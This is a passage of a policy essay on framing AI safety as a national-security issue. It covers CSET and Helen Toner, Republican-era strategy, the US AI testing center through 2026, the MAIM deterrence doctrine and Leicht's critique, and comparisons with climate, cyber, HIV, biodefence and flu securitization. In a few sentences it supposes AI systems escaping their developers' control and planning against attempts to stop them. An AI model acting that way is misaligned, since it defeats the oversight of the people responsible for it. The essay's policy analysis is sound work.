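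Muehlhauser was also unsure which policies would help. Stricter American regulation, for instance, might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If it also had a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average would fall to 20 units, at $50,000 each. Critics of the security route therefore don't have to show that it probably did harm, because even a moderate chance of serious harm would make it a much worse investment.

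In the interview *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Robert Wiblin asked Toner, who helped found CSET, whether the government might do better to stay out of AI. She replied that various agencies were going to act anyway, for example by restricting foreign students or companies, and that CSET hoped to make those actions better informed. She was sceptical of grand strategies, but said that officials were overworked and that someone who understood the technology could often "slightly tweak how things go". Her example was Robert Kennedy, who, according to one biographer, influenced decisions in the Cuban Missile Crisis because he thought about civilians more than the others in the room did.

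She acknowledged that a person who takes a government job hoping to be present at a critical moment will probably never see one.

Toner also used her access to argue against reflexively treating AI as a security matter. Shortly before the interview, she told a commission that advises Congress on China that AI was not like a rocket, which a country can keep inside its borders. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any sentence about policy to see whether it still made sense. Defenders of working through security institutions say it allows this sort of advice to be given, and an outsider would have had more trouble delivering it to that audience.

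A drawback of working this way is that advisers who want officials to trust them may have to put aside, perhaps for years, the problem that brought them to Washington. When Wiblin asked about future systems capable of general reasoning, Toner said they were interesting to read about at weekends but were not part of her day job. CSET needed to help with decisions that officials would face soon. Yet concern about much more powerful AI was a large part of why Open Philanthropy funded CSET.

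### Talking to Republicans

The argument changed after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. *Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, recommended "leaning into" goals that safety advocates shared with people who cared about American power. Better tracking of chips, for example, could reduce smuggling to China and help the government oversee AI. The Pentagon might become a key ally because it had far more money than the Commerce Department and Republicans were less likely to cut its budget. The post advised that new projects should at least avoid recommending anything that plainly conflicted with American security or economic interests.

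Critics worry most about that last piece of advice. It would rule out many international limits on AI before anyone had examined them, because such limits would fall most heavily on American companies. The post did name several treaty proposals as unlikely to succeed.

The post's forecasts had mixed results. It correctly predicted that Trump would revoke Biden's order on AI. It also predicted that the revocation would dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute, but the institute survived under a new name. And it predicted that Trump would maintain and escalate chip controls on China, but he later allowed sales of a chip much more powerful than the one Nvidia had been selling there.

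*Making a conservative case for alignment*, another forum post from November 2024, reported that policymakers responded strongly in conversation to accounts of weak security at AI companies and of Chinese theft of intellectual property. This evidence is the advocates' own description of their meetings, with no comparison group, and policymakers who respond strongly may still do nothing. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggested a more modest use of security arguments. A government that doesn't care about AI safety may still pay for people who can test and monitor AI, because they help it understand foreign threats.

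### Do the premises hold?

The premise about powers and secrets has the most support. The Defense Production Act and the 2018 export control law let officials make demands of companies that a university or a charity can't make. Government also holds classified knowledge that a scientist would need to check whether a chatbot's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work. But officials can use their legal powers for purposes that safety advocates don't share. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used a security power in a way that no safety researcher is known to have recommended.

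Security institutions also plan for rare disasters. Officials who prepare for nuclear attack don't need convincing that an unlikely catastrophe deserves money. But they are more used to disasters caused by an enemy. In IST's survey of security practitioners, misuse by adversaries ranked first among threats, followed by automated disinformation. A Hoover Institution essay likewise called for the government to go well beyond testing private products and to counter what "our most dangerous enemies" could do with AI, though it also proposed three circles of international cooperation, the widest for everyone worried about the risks. This argument is therefore stronger for pathogens and cyberattacks than for an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

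By 2026 there was good evidence that security concerns crossed party lines. In May, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's, wrote a joint article for The New York Times. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they recommended tighter chip controls and mandatory safety audits for the most capable models. The same month, Mahmood (2026) wrote in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that releases of new models "are now national security events". The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, published the paper.

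People can agree that AI is a security matter and still disagree about what to do. The same institute took the Pentagon's side when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A Republican who accepts the security framing may support audits but oppose limits on military use.

The remaining premise, that someone else would have advised officials if AI governance researchers had not, is plausible. Defence contractors and technology executives were already advising Washington, and Congress had created its AI commission before CSET opened. But if officials would have adopted the same policies without the researchers, the researchers deserve neither blame for the harm nor credit for the benefits. Defenders of working through security institutions therefore need cases where the replacement adviser would have said something different. Toner's warning to the China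 commission may be one, though nobody knows who would have testified in her place.

### What the route achieved

| Result | What safety advocates gained | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order | The government had to hear about very large training runs and their safety tests | Under fifteen months |
| Classified testing for nuclear, biological and cyber risks | Experts with clearances could test models, often without safeguards | From 2024, and still growing in May 2026 |
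| A government testing center | Permanent staff and testing agreements with developers | From 2023, under three names, but it stopped publishing in 2026 |

The reporting duties were the only one of these results that legally bound companies. Biden based them on the Defense Production Act, and they applied to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Reaching that number would take about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips a little over three months, running at 40 percent of their rated speed. Such a threshold is easy to check in advance, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations.

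Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 is a problem for this defense. The duties rested on a national-security law and addressed national-security risks, yet they ended when the presidency changed party. Republicans saw them as Biden's regulation of an American industry, and Trump could end them on his own because Congress had never voted on them.

Voluntary testing did better. In late 2024 the AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, formed a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. NIST reports that the group kept expanding after Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute in June 2025.

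Companies gave these testers unusual access. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and their agreements allowed testing in classified settings. When a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, testers learn how well its safeguards work but little about what the model can do without them. Executive Gov reported in May 2026 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new administration's policies.

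The security rationale probably helped the center survive. Trump's AI Action Plan kept the center's work on cyberattacks and weapons, which the administration could describe as national security. But it directed NIST to remove three topics associated with Democrats (misinformation, diversity and climate change) from its guidance on AI risk. Voluntary participation also protected the center, because it gave companies little reason to lobby for its closure.

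The center's position worsened in 2026, and security was again part of the reason. The June executive order told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a classified test for hacking ability. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. That month Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let the center keep working and publish where possible. He stressed that its public tests had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's Chinese models. His letter supports the claim that security can win Republican defenders for AI testing, though he valued the center largely for helping the US compete with China.

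*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the center's director resigned in July after three months in the job. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

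Some public work continued through a partner, Scale AI, which released a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as the first from the company's partnership with the center. Officials could still learn what the most capable models might do, but outside researchers, legislators and foreign governments learned much less from the center than they had a year earlier.

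### "Superintelligence Strategy"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to express AI safety in the language of security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the national commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. The paper argues against a hands-off policy because it would ignore the dangers, a voluntary moratorium because it would be impossible to enforce, and an American project to monopolize superintelligence because it would provoke China.

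*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a plan that combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness includes making more chips in the United States and bringing AI into the armed forces.

The deterrence part, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is the most original. If one country seemed close to building a superintelligence, its rival would expect either to be dominated by that country or to face an AI that nobody controls, so it would have reason to sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and eventually bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none should try to build a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in roughly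 this position. They want governments to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack and by building large data centres far from cities.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the most complete version of the policy-leverage defense because it uses each government's fear of its rivals as a reason for restraint. Katzke and Futerman had also argued that a race would invite attack, but they wanted an agreement with inspections. Such an agreement requires trust, much of which MAIM replaces with a threat.

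Whether the threat of sabotage would deter a government depends on how much it values superintelligence. In an invented example, a government values success at 9 and would lose 1 if sabotage ruined its project. If s is the probability that sabotage succeeds, going ahead is worth 9(1 − s) − s, or 9 − 10s, so the government holds back only if s is above 90 percent. If sabotage also led to a wider war, raising the total loss from 1 to 27, going ahead would be worth 9(1 − s) − 27s, or 9 − 36s, and the government would hold back if s were above 25 percent. The more a government values superintelligence, the more the doctrine relies on near-certain sabotage or on the risk of war.

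In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeated that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If states will threaten to attack rivals' data centres anyway, strategists may as well help to stabilize those threats. Toner had defended CSET similarly, saying that agencies would act with or without its advice, but she was talking about rules for students and companies rather than attacks on data centres.

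The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organization, urged policymakers to implement the strategy. A year earlier it had co-sponsored SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed. An advocate could reasonably conclude from that defeat that deterrence would be better received in Trump's Washington than liability and safety plans. No government has publicly adopted MAIM.

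### Leicht's reply

Anton Leicht responded to the strategy within about a week of its publication, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He objected less to the mechanism of sabotage than to its underlying assumption that security agencies would inevitably take charge of advanced AI. He used "securitization" to mean any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to the national-security world, which is closer to the Paris School's concern with routine control than to the Copenhagen School's focus on emergencies.

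He thought the barriers were strong. Private investors were paying for progress, competition between American companies was producing it, and the technology executives in Trump's coalition wanted the government to keep out. Trump spoke almost entirely about civilian uses when he announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for OpenAI's data centres.

Leicht then suggested several reasons why so many people treated securitization as certain. AI companies could use close government ties to keep out new competitors, and defence contractors could win long contracts. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would never regulate a consumer product might agree to make a strategic weapon safe. Others heard these influential people talk about security and reframed their own proposals in the same terms. Each might be making a sensible political choice, but together they would help to bring about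 the securitization they predicted.

He admitted that supporting securitization was reasonable, but wanted people to argue for it openly instead of treating it as settled. He warned that secrecy would weaken expert criticism and democratic oversight, that securitization would be very hard to reverse, and that military competition could make developers cut more corners on safety. He added that securitization might damage the commercial industry that had given the United States its lead.

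### What later events bore out

Leicht's warning about oversight has held up best. By the end of 2026, the US government was using a secret test to decide which models it wanted to see early and had not published the terms of that access. Its testing center no longer released its research. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepted that advanced AI deserves some security attention but objected that "a narrow few" were deciding who may use it. It contrasted the American system with the European Union's AI Act, which sets out publicly when officials may demand information or evaluate a model. Government access therefore did not require secrecy. Even with the secrecy in the United States, judges, members of Congress and journalists continued to question what officials had done.

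Leicht's account of the barriers was right for about a year. Companies still pay for AI development, no government has nationalized a leading laboratory, and the Trump administration often put business first. But Leicht thought near-term AI had comparatively little military value, and he saw no strong push to build the armed forces around it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered such a push in January 2026, and in April Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking abilities. That announcement is a good candidate for the kind of external shock that Leicht had allowed could overcome the barriers.

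The same sequence makes it harder to prove that the prediction of securitization was self-fulfilling. The new models' capabilities were the clearest cause of the June restrictions, and officials might have responded the same way if nobody had predicted securitization. There is better evidence that organizations adapted to the shift they expected. RUSI observed that even independent evaluators had begun to move their work towards national security. Leicht had joked that everyone should hurry to rename the safety institute, and Lutnick renamed it three months later, although he said he was acting against people who used security as an excuse for regulation.

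The claim that securitization is irreversible was too strong. Trump ended Biden's reporting duties in a day, abandoned the worldwide chip-licensing rule, and let Anthropic restore its models after eighteen days. Each step reversed an individual decision, which a president or a department can do quickly. Leicht was more concerned with secrets, budgets and contractors' privileged positions. The NSA's new role in choosing which models to examine is only six months old.

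Leicht also predicted that free-market conservatives, opponents of an arms race and safety advocates could form a coalition against securitization. Something like it appeared in 2026, when groups from the left and the right criticized licensing by private letter, and others filed briefs supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. But several of these critics wanted Congress to give the government clear powers to review or block dangerous models, which would give the state a larger role than it had in the commercial-first policy Leicht favored.

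## What happened when climate, cyber and disease became security issues?

Environmentalists, computer scientists and AIDS campaigners had to decide whether to ask security institutions for help years before AI safety advocates faced the same choice. The cases differ in who made the securitizing move, what they said was under threat, who accepted the claim, what money or powers followed, and what happened to cooperation between countries. They differ too much to support a general rule that the security label helps or harms.

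### The Pentagon and the environment

According to Floyd's *Security and the Environment*, the US National Security Strategy first mentioned environmental security in 1991, and officials came to use the term routinely under Bill Clinton. The Cold War had ended, so the defence establishment needed new dangers to justify its budget. The public was also angry about toxic waste on military bases. Members of Congress, including Al Gore, wanted the armed forces to become good stewards of the environment.

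The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon led a group in Toronto which argued that shortages of cropland and water could contribute to violence within countries. After a magazine essay made the idea famous in 1994, he briefed Vice President Al Gore twice. Floyd found in *The Environmental Security Debate and Its Significance for Climate Change* (2008) that the theory affected what officials said but led to little policy.

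The Pentagon's own programme achieved more. Floyd (2010), in *The Clinton administrations and environmental security*, notes that the Pentagon was the only agency with an office dedicated to environmental security. It had a stable budget of $5 billion a year from 1994 to 2000. Some results were useful, including a joint effort to clean up and store spent nuclear fuel around Murmansk in Russia. At home, though, the programme mostly made the armed forces comply with environmental laws that already applied to them.

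Floyd used this case to revise securitization theory. The Copenhagen School asks whether an audience accepted the threat, but Floyd asks whether anyone changed their behaviour because of it, and who gained. Officials had said they were protecting the American people, but Floyd concluded that the security agencies benefited most, gaining a new purpose and keeping their funding, and took this as a clue to their motives. That inference is questionable, because people can benefit from a policy they supported for other reasons, and families living near a polluted base benefited too.

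Floyd's account of what happened next is more convincing. George W. Bush's administration stopped treating the environment as a security issue, and the programmes almost disappeared from its agenda. Wæver had expected desecuritization to return an issue to ordinary political debate, but in this case hardly anyone in government debated it. AI safety advocates who gain support through one administration's security policy also risk losing it under the next, as happened in January 2025 with the reporting duties Biden had imposed.

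### Climate change at the Security Council

In 2006, the CNA Corporation, an American defence research organization, asked 11 retired generals and admirals to study climate change. One of their findings, as listed by the Wilson Center, was that climate change was a "threat multiplier" in some of the world's most volatile regions. The argument is that a drought seldom starts a war by itself but can make an existing conflict more violent. Ghana's representative at the United Nations gave an example in 2007. As the Sahara expanded, Fulani herders were reportedly arming themselves with assault rifles to confront farmers who had lost patience with their cattle.

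The argument that climate change is a "threat multiplier", meaning that it worsens familiar threats, can persuade an officer who has no interest in the environment. But it doesn't necessarily lead to cuts in emissions, because a defence department can respond by preparing for those threats and protecting its coastal bases from the sea.

Britain brought climate change to the Security Council on 17 April 2007. BBC News reported that British officials compared the meeting to the Council's January 2000 debate on HIV, which one of them called a "turning point" in action on the disease. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007), the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said the issue was "our collective security", not narrow national security. In securitization theory, this was a macrosecuritizing move.

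Framing climate change as a security issue was meant to unite countries, but it divided them at the UN Security Council. Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, said that climate change was as dangerous to them as guns and bombs were to large nations. China replied that the Council had neither the expertise nor the broad membership to deal with it. Pakistan made a similar objection for the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, and accused the Council of encroaching on the work of other UN bodies. Congo's representative wanted the Council to sound the alarm but leave the details to others.

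The Council returned to the subject in later debates and informal meetings despite continuing objections from China and Russia, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and Climate Change*. In December 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed what would have been the Council's first resolution devoted to climate and security. The draft called the effects of climate change "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability", according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). It would have asked the secretary-general to make climate risk a central part of the UN's conflict prevention work.

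Twelve of the Security Council's 15 members voted for the draft resolution on climate-related security risk, but Russia vetoed it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* records that India also voted against it and China abstained. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, used securitization theory's own term when he warned against the "securitization of climate issues". He accepted that climate change could affect peace, but said the draft would give rich countries an excuse to avoid their responsibilities for emissions and aid. India wanted $1 trillion in climate finance and opposed handing the subject to a body in which developing countries had little say. Russia called the draft an attempt to divert attention from the real causes of conflicts.

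Some supporters also had doubts. Kenya voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it, because it thought passing the text without broad agreement was risky. Crisis Group reported that France had worried that a Russian veto would set back discussion of the subject.

The resolution would not have created emergency powers. The American ambassador called it a modest step, and Krampe and de Coning expected the UN's work on climate and security to keep growing without it. The opponents mainly objected to who would decide. China has raised a similar objection about AI governance.

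The dispute did little visible damage to cooperation on emissions, because governments negotiated those in a separate forum, where they had concluded the Paris Agreement in 2015. The United States and China issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow only a month before the veto. When Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington in August 2022, it was responding to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Floyd's warning that climate security "may inhibit much needed cooperation" is plausible, but US–China relations seem to have mattered more.

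### Emergency language, ordinary measures

Oels had concluded that the securitization of climate change failed by the Copenhagen School's criteria. Corry explains this differently, arguing that much of what scholars took for securitization was riskification. Governments mostly responded with long-term targets, forecasts and adaptation plans. The 2021 draft fits this description, since even its drafters wrote of risks and prevention.

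*Politics for the day after tomorrow* accepts that climate change has been securitized in language, but observes that apocalyptic warnings rarely lead to exceptional measures and tend to produce piecemeal, technocratic ones instead. It argues that this happens because climate politics combines the logic of security with the logic of risk. Others think the Copenhagen School uses the wrong threshold for success. *Securitisation and the Environment* cites Maria Julia Trombetta's view that environmental securitization succeeded whenever it produced policies that governments would not otherwise have adopted. Trombetta's test is easier to meet, but it requires judging what governments would have done anyway, which is hard when so many others campaign on the same problem.

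Uchaev and Kvartalnov blame the system of sovereign states. States make plans and treaties as if they will exist indefinitely. Someone who says humanity may end is therefore also questioning whether a world of separate states can continue, so officials who represent those states have reason to treat the danger as permanent instead.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov test this on the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. At a conference in Toronto in 1988, scientists and officials warned that the consequences of changing the atmosphere could be "second only to a global nuclear war". Four years later governments signed a climate convention that bound none of them to a fixed cut in emissions. But in 1987 the same system of states had agreed to phase down the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, so sovereignty can't explain both results by itself. A simpler explanation is cost, since a few companies made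 the ozone-depleting chemicals and could develop substitutes, while nearly every economy ran on fossil fuels.

### Cascades, credit cards and experts

In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an example of a securitizing move with little effect on other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, argued that the move had since succeeded. They pointed to Clinton's 1996 commission on critical infrastructure, the prominence of cyber security in the new Department of Homeland Security, and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre that opened in Estonia in 2008. In 2007, after Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers had overloaded the websites of the country's president, parliament and companies in what commentators called the first war in cyberspace.

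People have little reason to protect a computer network for its own sake. Hansen and Nissenbaum explain that speakers succeed in making networks a security issue by connecting them to something people already want to protect, such as the state or the economy. They identify three features of this process.

"Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School" (2009) uses the term hypersecuritization for warnings of a chain of disasters in which a damaged network brings down banks, public services and the armed forces almost at once. Nothing on that scale had happened by 2009, so speakers borrowed comparisons such as "electronic Pearl Harbor". Planners for nuclear war could refer to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The lack of a precedent makes cyber warnings easy to dismiss as exaggerated but also hard to disprove, and the scale of the possible loss makes people reluctant to ignore them.

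The second is an appeal to everyday experience. People whose credit card numbers have been stolen may more easily believe that foreign hackers could empty a bank. In June 2007, 20,000 Danes went without their medicines because a government server broke down, without any attack. This appeal also makes ordinary people partly responsible for security. In its 2003 strategy, the American government told everyone who depended on cyberspace to secure their own part of it, since an infected home computer could help attack others.

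Hansen and Nissenbaum call the third feature technification, which means treating a political question as a technical one that only experts can answer. Few voters can check a claim about computer security, and companies and armed forces keep much of the evidence secret, so experts can make securitizing moves while appearing politically neutral. Hansen and Nissenbaum warn against confusing technification with desecuritization, because technification can remove an issue from public debate without returning it to ordinary politics.

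Their evidence that cyber security had been securitized consists mostly of commissions, strategies and new offices, which a strict Copenhagen reader would regard as normal government. The growth of military cyber forces is better evidence. US Cyber Command started in 2010 under a general who also ran the National Security Agency (NSA). By 2018 it had 133 teams and the same rank as the commands that run American operations in Europe and the Pacific. That year Donald Trump also made it easier for the military to operate inside foreign networks without getting the president's approval each time. China created a force for cyber and space operations at the end of 2015, Germany set up a cyber command in 2017, and Britain announced a National Cyber Force in 2020.

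These forces need unknown flaws in software, and a government that keeps a flaw secret for its own use leaves everyone else exposed to it. In 2017 someone published a hacking tool that the NSA had built around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. North Korean hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine around the world and did about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate. NotPetya came close to the cascading disaster that speakers had predicted, and the NSA had helped make it possible.

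### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

American officials had complained for years that Chinese government hackers were stealing companies' secrets and giving them to Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with such hacking. In the summer of 2015 American officials discovered the full extent of a theft of personnel records covering more than 21 million people, and they prepared economic sanctions. On 25 September, during a state visit to Washington, Xi Jinping agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. They also agreed to set up a hotline and hold regular ministerial talks about cybercrime.

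The agreement did not cover spying on governments, so it would have allowed the theft of personnel records. The United States was not willing to give up that kind of spying either. Both countries could accept the agreement partly because it did not restrict their military and intelligence competition.

Chinese commercial hacking declined. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen since mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Thirteen of the groups still broke into organizations in the United States, Europe or Japan after the agreement. The timing suggests that the criminal charges, the publicity and Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military contributed to the decline, along with the threat of sanctions. The hackers may also have become harder to detect, which would make compliance look better than it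 was.

The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a hacking campaign that had reached more than 45 technology companies. By then the two countries were in a trade war. The agreement shows that governments that describe each other as cyber threats can still make a narrow deal, at least when one of them can detect violations and has a penalty ready. It also shows that such a deal can weaken as the broader relationship does.

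Broader cooperation had similar limits. In July 2015, a group of governments at the UN agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. Five months later, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

### HIV as a threat to peace

The Security Council held its first debate on a health issue on 10 January 2000, with Al Gore in the chair. The Clinton administration argued that AIDS was killing so many soldiers, teachers and officials in Africa that it could destabilize whole countries. In July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1308, which said the epidemic might threaten stability and security if unchecked. Its requests were narrower, dealing mainly with peacekeepers, who could catch or spread the virus, and encouraging voluntary testing and counselling.

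Stefan Elbe's article *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* weighs the benefits and harms of calling the disease a security issue. The label could bring attention and money to a disease that many governments had neglected. But it could also shift the response from civil society towards military and intelligence organizations that have the power to override patients' rights. Governments might treat soldiers and elites first because security depends on them, and might help other countries only as far as their national interest required. Calling the disease an overwhelming threat could also increase the stigma that campaigners were trying to reduce.

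Elbe did not conclude that people should avoid the security argument. In another article, Elbe argued that recognizing the security dimensions of HIV/AIDS could help bring the response up to the scale of the problem, and that armed forces, a high-risk group that can spread the virus, could help reduce transmission. Selgelid and Enemark's *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* considers a stricter approach that would reserve securitization for fast-spreading pathogens, because securitization may involve suspending people's rights. HIV spreads slowly, so it would probably not qualify.

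Funding did follow the Council's debate. Governments and private donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and in 2003 George W. Bush announced an American programme of $15 billion over five years. But Bush called his programme "a work of mercy", and evangelical Christians were among its strongest supporters. The price of treatment had also fallen from more than $10,000 a year to a few hundred dollars. The debate probably helped put AIDS on the agenda of heads of government, a smaller effect than the British official's phrase "turning point" implies.

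Some of the feared harms were also small. Health agencies and charities, not armies, spent most of the money. Many armed forces rejected recruits with HIV, but the American military had been doing so since 1985. Cooperation grew, which may have been easier because nobody had to name an enemy.

### Anthrax and American biodefence

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. They arrived within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and the Bush administration easily persuaded Congress that biological terrorism threatened the public. Annual civilian spending on biodefence rose from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs that had no commercial market.

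Congress was the enabling audience for the money, but other measures needed other people's consent. The administration also wanted to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox, but fewer than 40,000 volunteered. The vaccine could cause serious side effects, and nobody had seen a case of the disease for 25 years.

The spending had lasting benefits. An agency that Congress created in 2006 to develop medical defences later paid for much of the work on Covid-19 vaccines. But in 2005 more than 700 microbiologists complained in an open letter that biodefence was drawing research money away from more common diseases. Laboratories for dangerous pathogens also multiplied so quickly that by 2009, according to congressional auditors, no federal agency knew how many there were.

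More laboratories meant more people who could misuse a pathogen. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his expertise and his anthrax from a programme meant to protect Americans.

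The United States rejected the draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001, two months before anyone posted the anthrax letters, so the letters did not cause the negotiations to fail. American officials thought the inspections would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

### Indonesia's flu samples

Flu experts need samples from every outbreak to track how the virus is changing and to prepare vaccines. For decades, countries sent these samples free to World Health Organization (WHO) laboratories. By 2005, rich governments were describing a possible pandemic of H5N1 bird flu as a security threat, and President Bush had asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for one, much of it for vaccines and drugs for Americans.

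Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 than almost any other country. Around the end of 2006, its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending virus samples after learning that an Australian company had made a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia could not have afforded the vaccine and might not have been able to get any at all. Supari claimed sovereignty over viruses found in the country and suspected that American laboratories might use them to make weapons.

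Officials in other countries accused Indonesia of endangering the world. But by treating the virus as a grave threat, rich governments had shown Indonesia how valuable its samples were. Supari's complaint about access looked stronger in 2009, when a different flu caused a pandemic and wealthy countries had already reserved most of the early vaccine supply.

In May 2011, after four years of negotiations, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential. Companies that use WHO's flu network together pay a yearly contribution, originally about $28 million, and those that receive samples commit to providing some of their products to poorer countries, for instance as donations or at lower prices. The framework restored cooperation by giving the countries that supply samples something in return. It covers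 only one kind of virus, and when WHO's members adopted a wider pandemic agreement in 2025, they left the rules on sharing other pathogens for later negotiation.

### Where AI fits

Cyber security is the closest precedent for AI because the threats overlap and many of the same institutions are involved. The NSA's classified test of AI models is an example of technification in Hansen and Nissenbaum's sense. Predictions about superintelligence also rely on unprecedented cascading disasters. But ordinary users, who can install software updates to improve their cyber security, can do much less about AI because only a few companies can change how the most capable models behave.

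In cyber security, governments mostly try to protect companies from outsiders, but with AI they may have to protect a company from spies and also protect the public from its product. Climate change is more like AI in this respect, since the harm comes from products that companies sell legally and at a profit. But scientists can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's help, while governments depend heavily on AI developers to learn what their models can do. Some officials also expect AI to let one country dominate the others, which no country expects to achieve by burning more coal.

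Disease is the best comparison for AI that escapes its developers' control. A virus can spread to any country, whoever released it, so rivals share an interest in stopping it. The anthrax case is also a warning about defensive research, since models that agencies train or modify to test for dangerous abilities could be stolen or misused. Unlike a virus, though, an AI system may be able to plan and respond to attempts to stop it, and it is also very useful.

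Indonesia's refusal is most directly relevant to the US–China channel for AI incidents. A government that reports an incident reveals a weakness and may prompt new restrictions. The channel would warn it of the other side's accidents, but no public document promises anything comparable to a share of the vaccine. China might reasonably ask for something in return, but it most wants access to chips, which Washington is least willing to share.

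Across these cases, cooperation was easiest on HIV, where nobody was the enemy. Naming an enemy didn't prevent a deal on commercial hacking, but the deal was narrow and short-lived. There are only a few cases, and they are well known partly because they were dramatic, so they are weak evidence for how often either outcome occurs.

| Case | Who made the move | What was under threat | Who accepted it | Money or powers | Cooperation |
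|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental policy, 1990s | Clinton administration | The American people | Security agencies | $5 billion a year for the Pentagon | Some, including nuclear clean-up in Russia |
| Climate at the UN, 2007–2021 | Britain, then Ireland and Niger | Collective security | Most Council members, but not Russia, India or China | None from the vetoed resolution | Continued in separate climate talks |
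| Cyber security | Officials, companies and experts | Networks, the economy and the state | Governments and armed forces | Military cyber commands | A narrow deal in 2015 that broke down |
| HIV, 2000 | Clinton administration | Stability in Africa | The whole Security Council | Large funds, mostly for other reasons | Grew |
| US biodefence, from 2001 | Bush administration | The American public | Congress, but few health workers | Billions for drugs and laboratories | Inspection talks had already failed |
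| H5N1 flu, from 2005 | Rich governments and WHO | Their own people and the world | Many governments, but Indonesia disputed the terms | Vaccine and drug stockpiles | Broke down, then resumed under new rules |
| AI, to December 2026 | Officials, companies and some researchers | The United States, "the free world" or humanity | Parts of the US government | Chip controls and secret tests | Talks and an incident channel, but no limits |

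## When is a security framing of AI justified?

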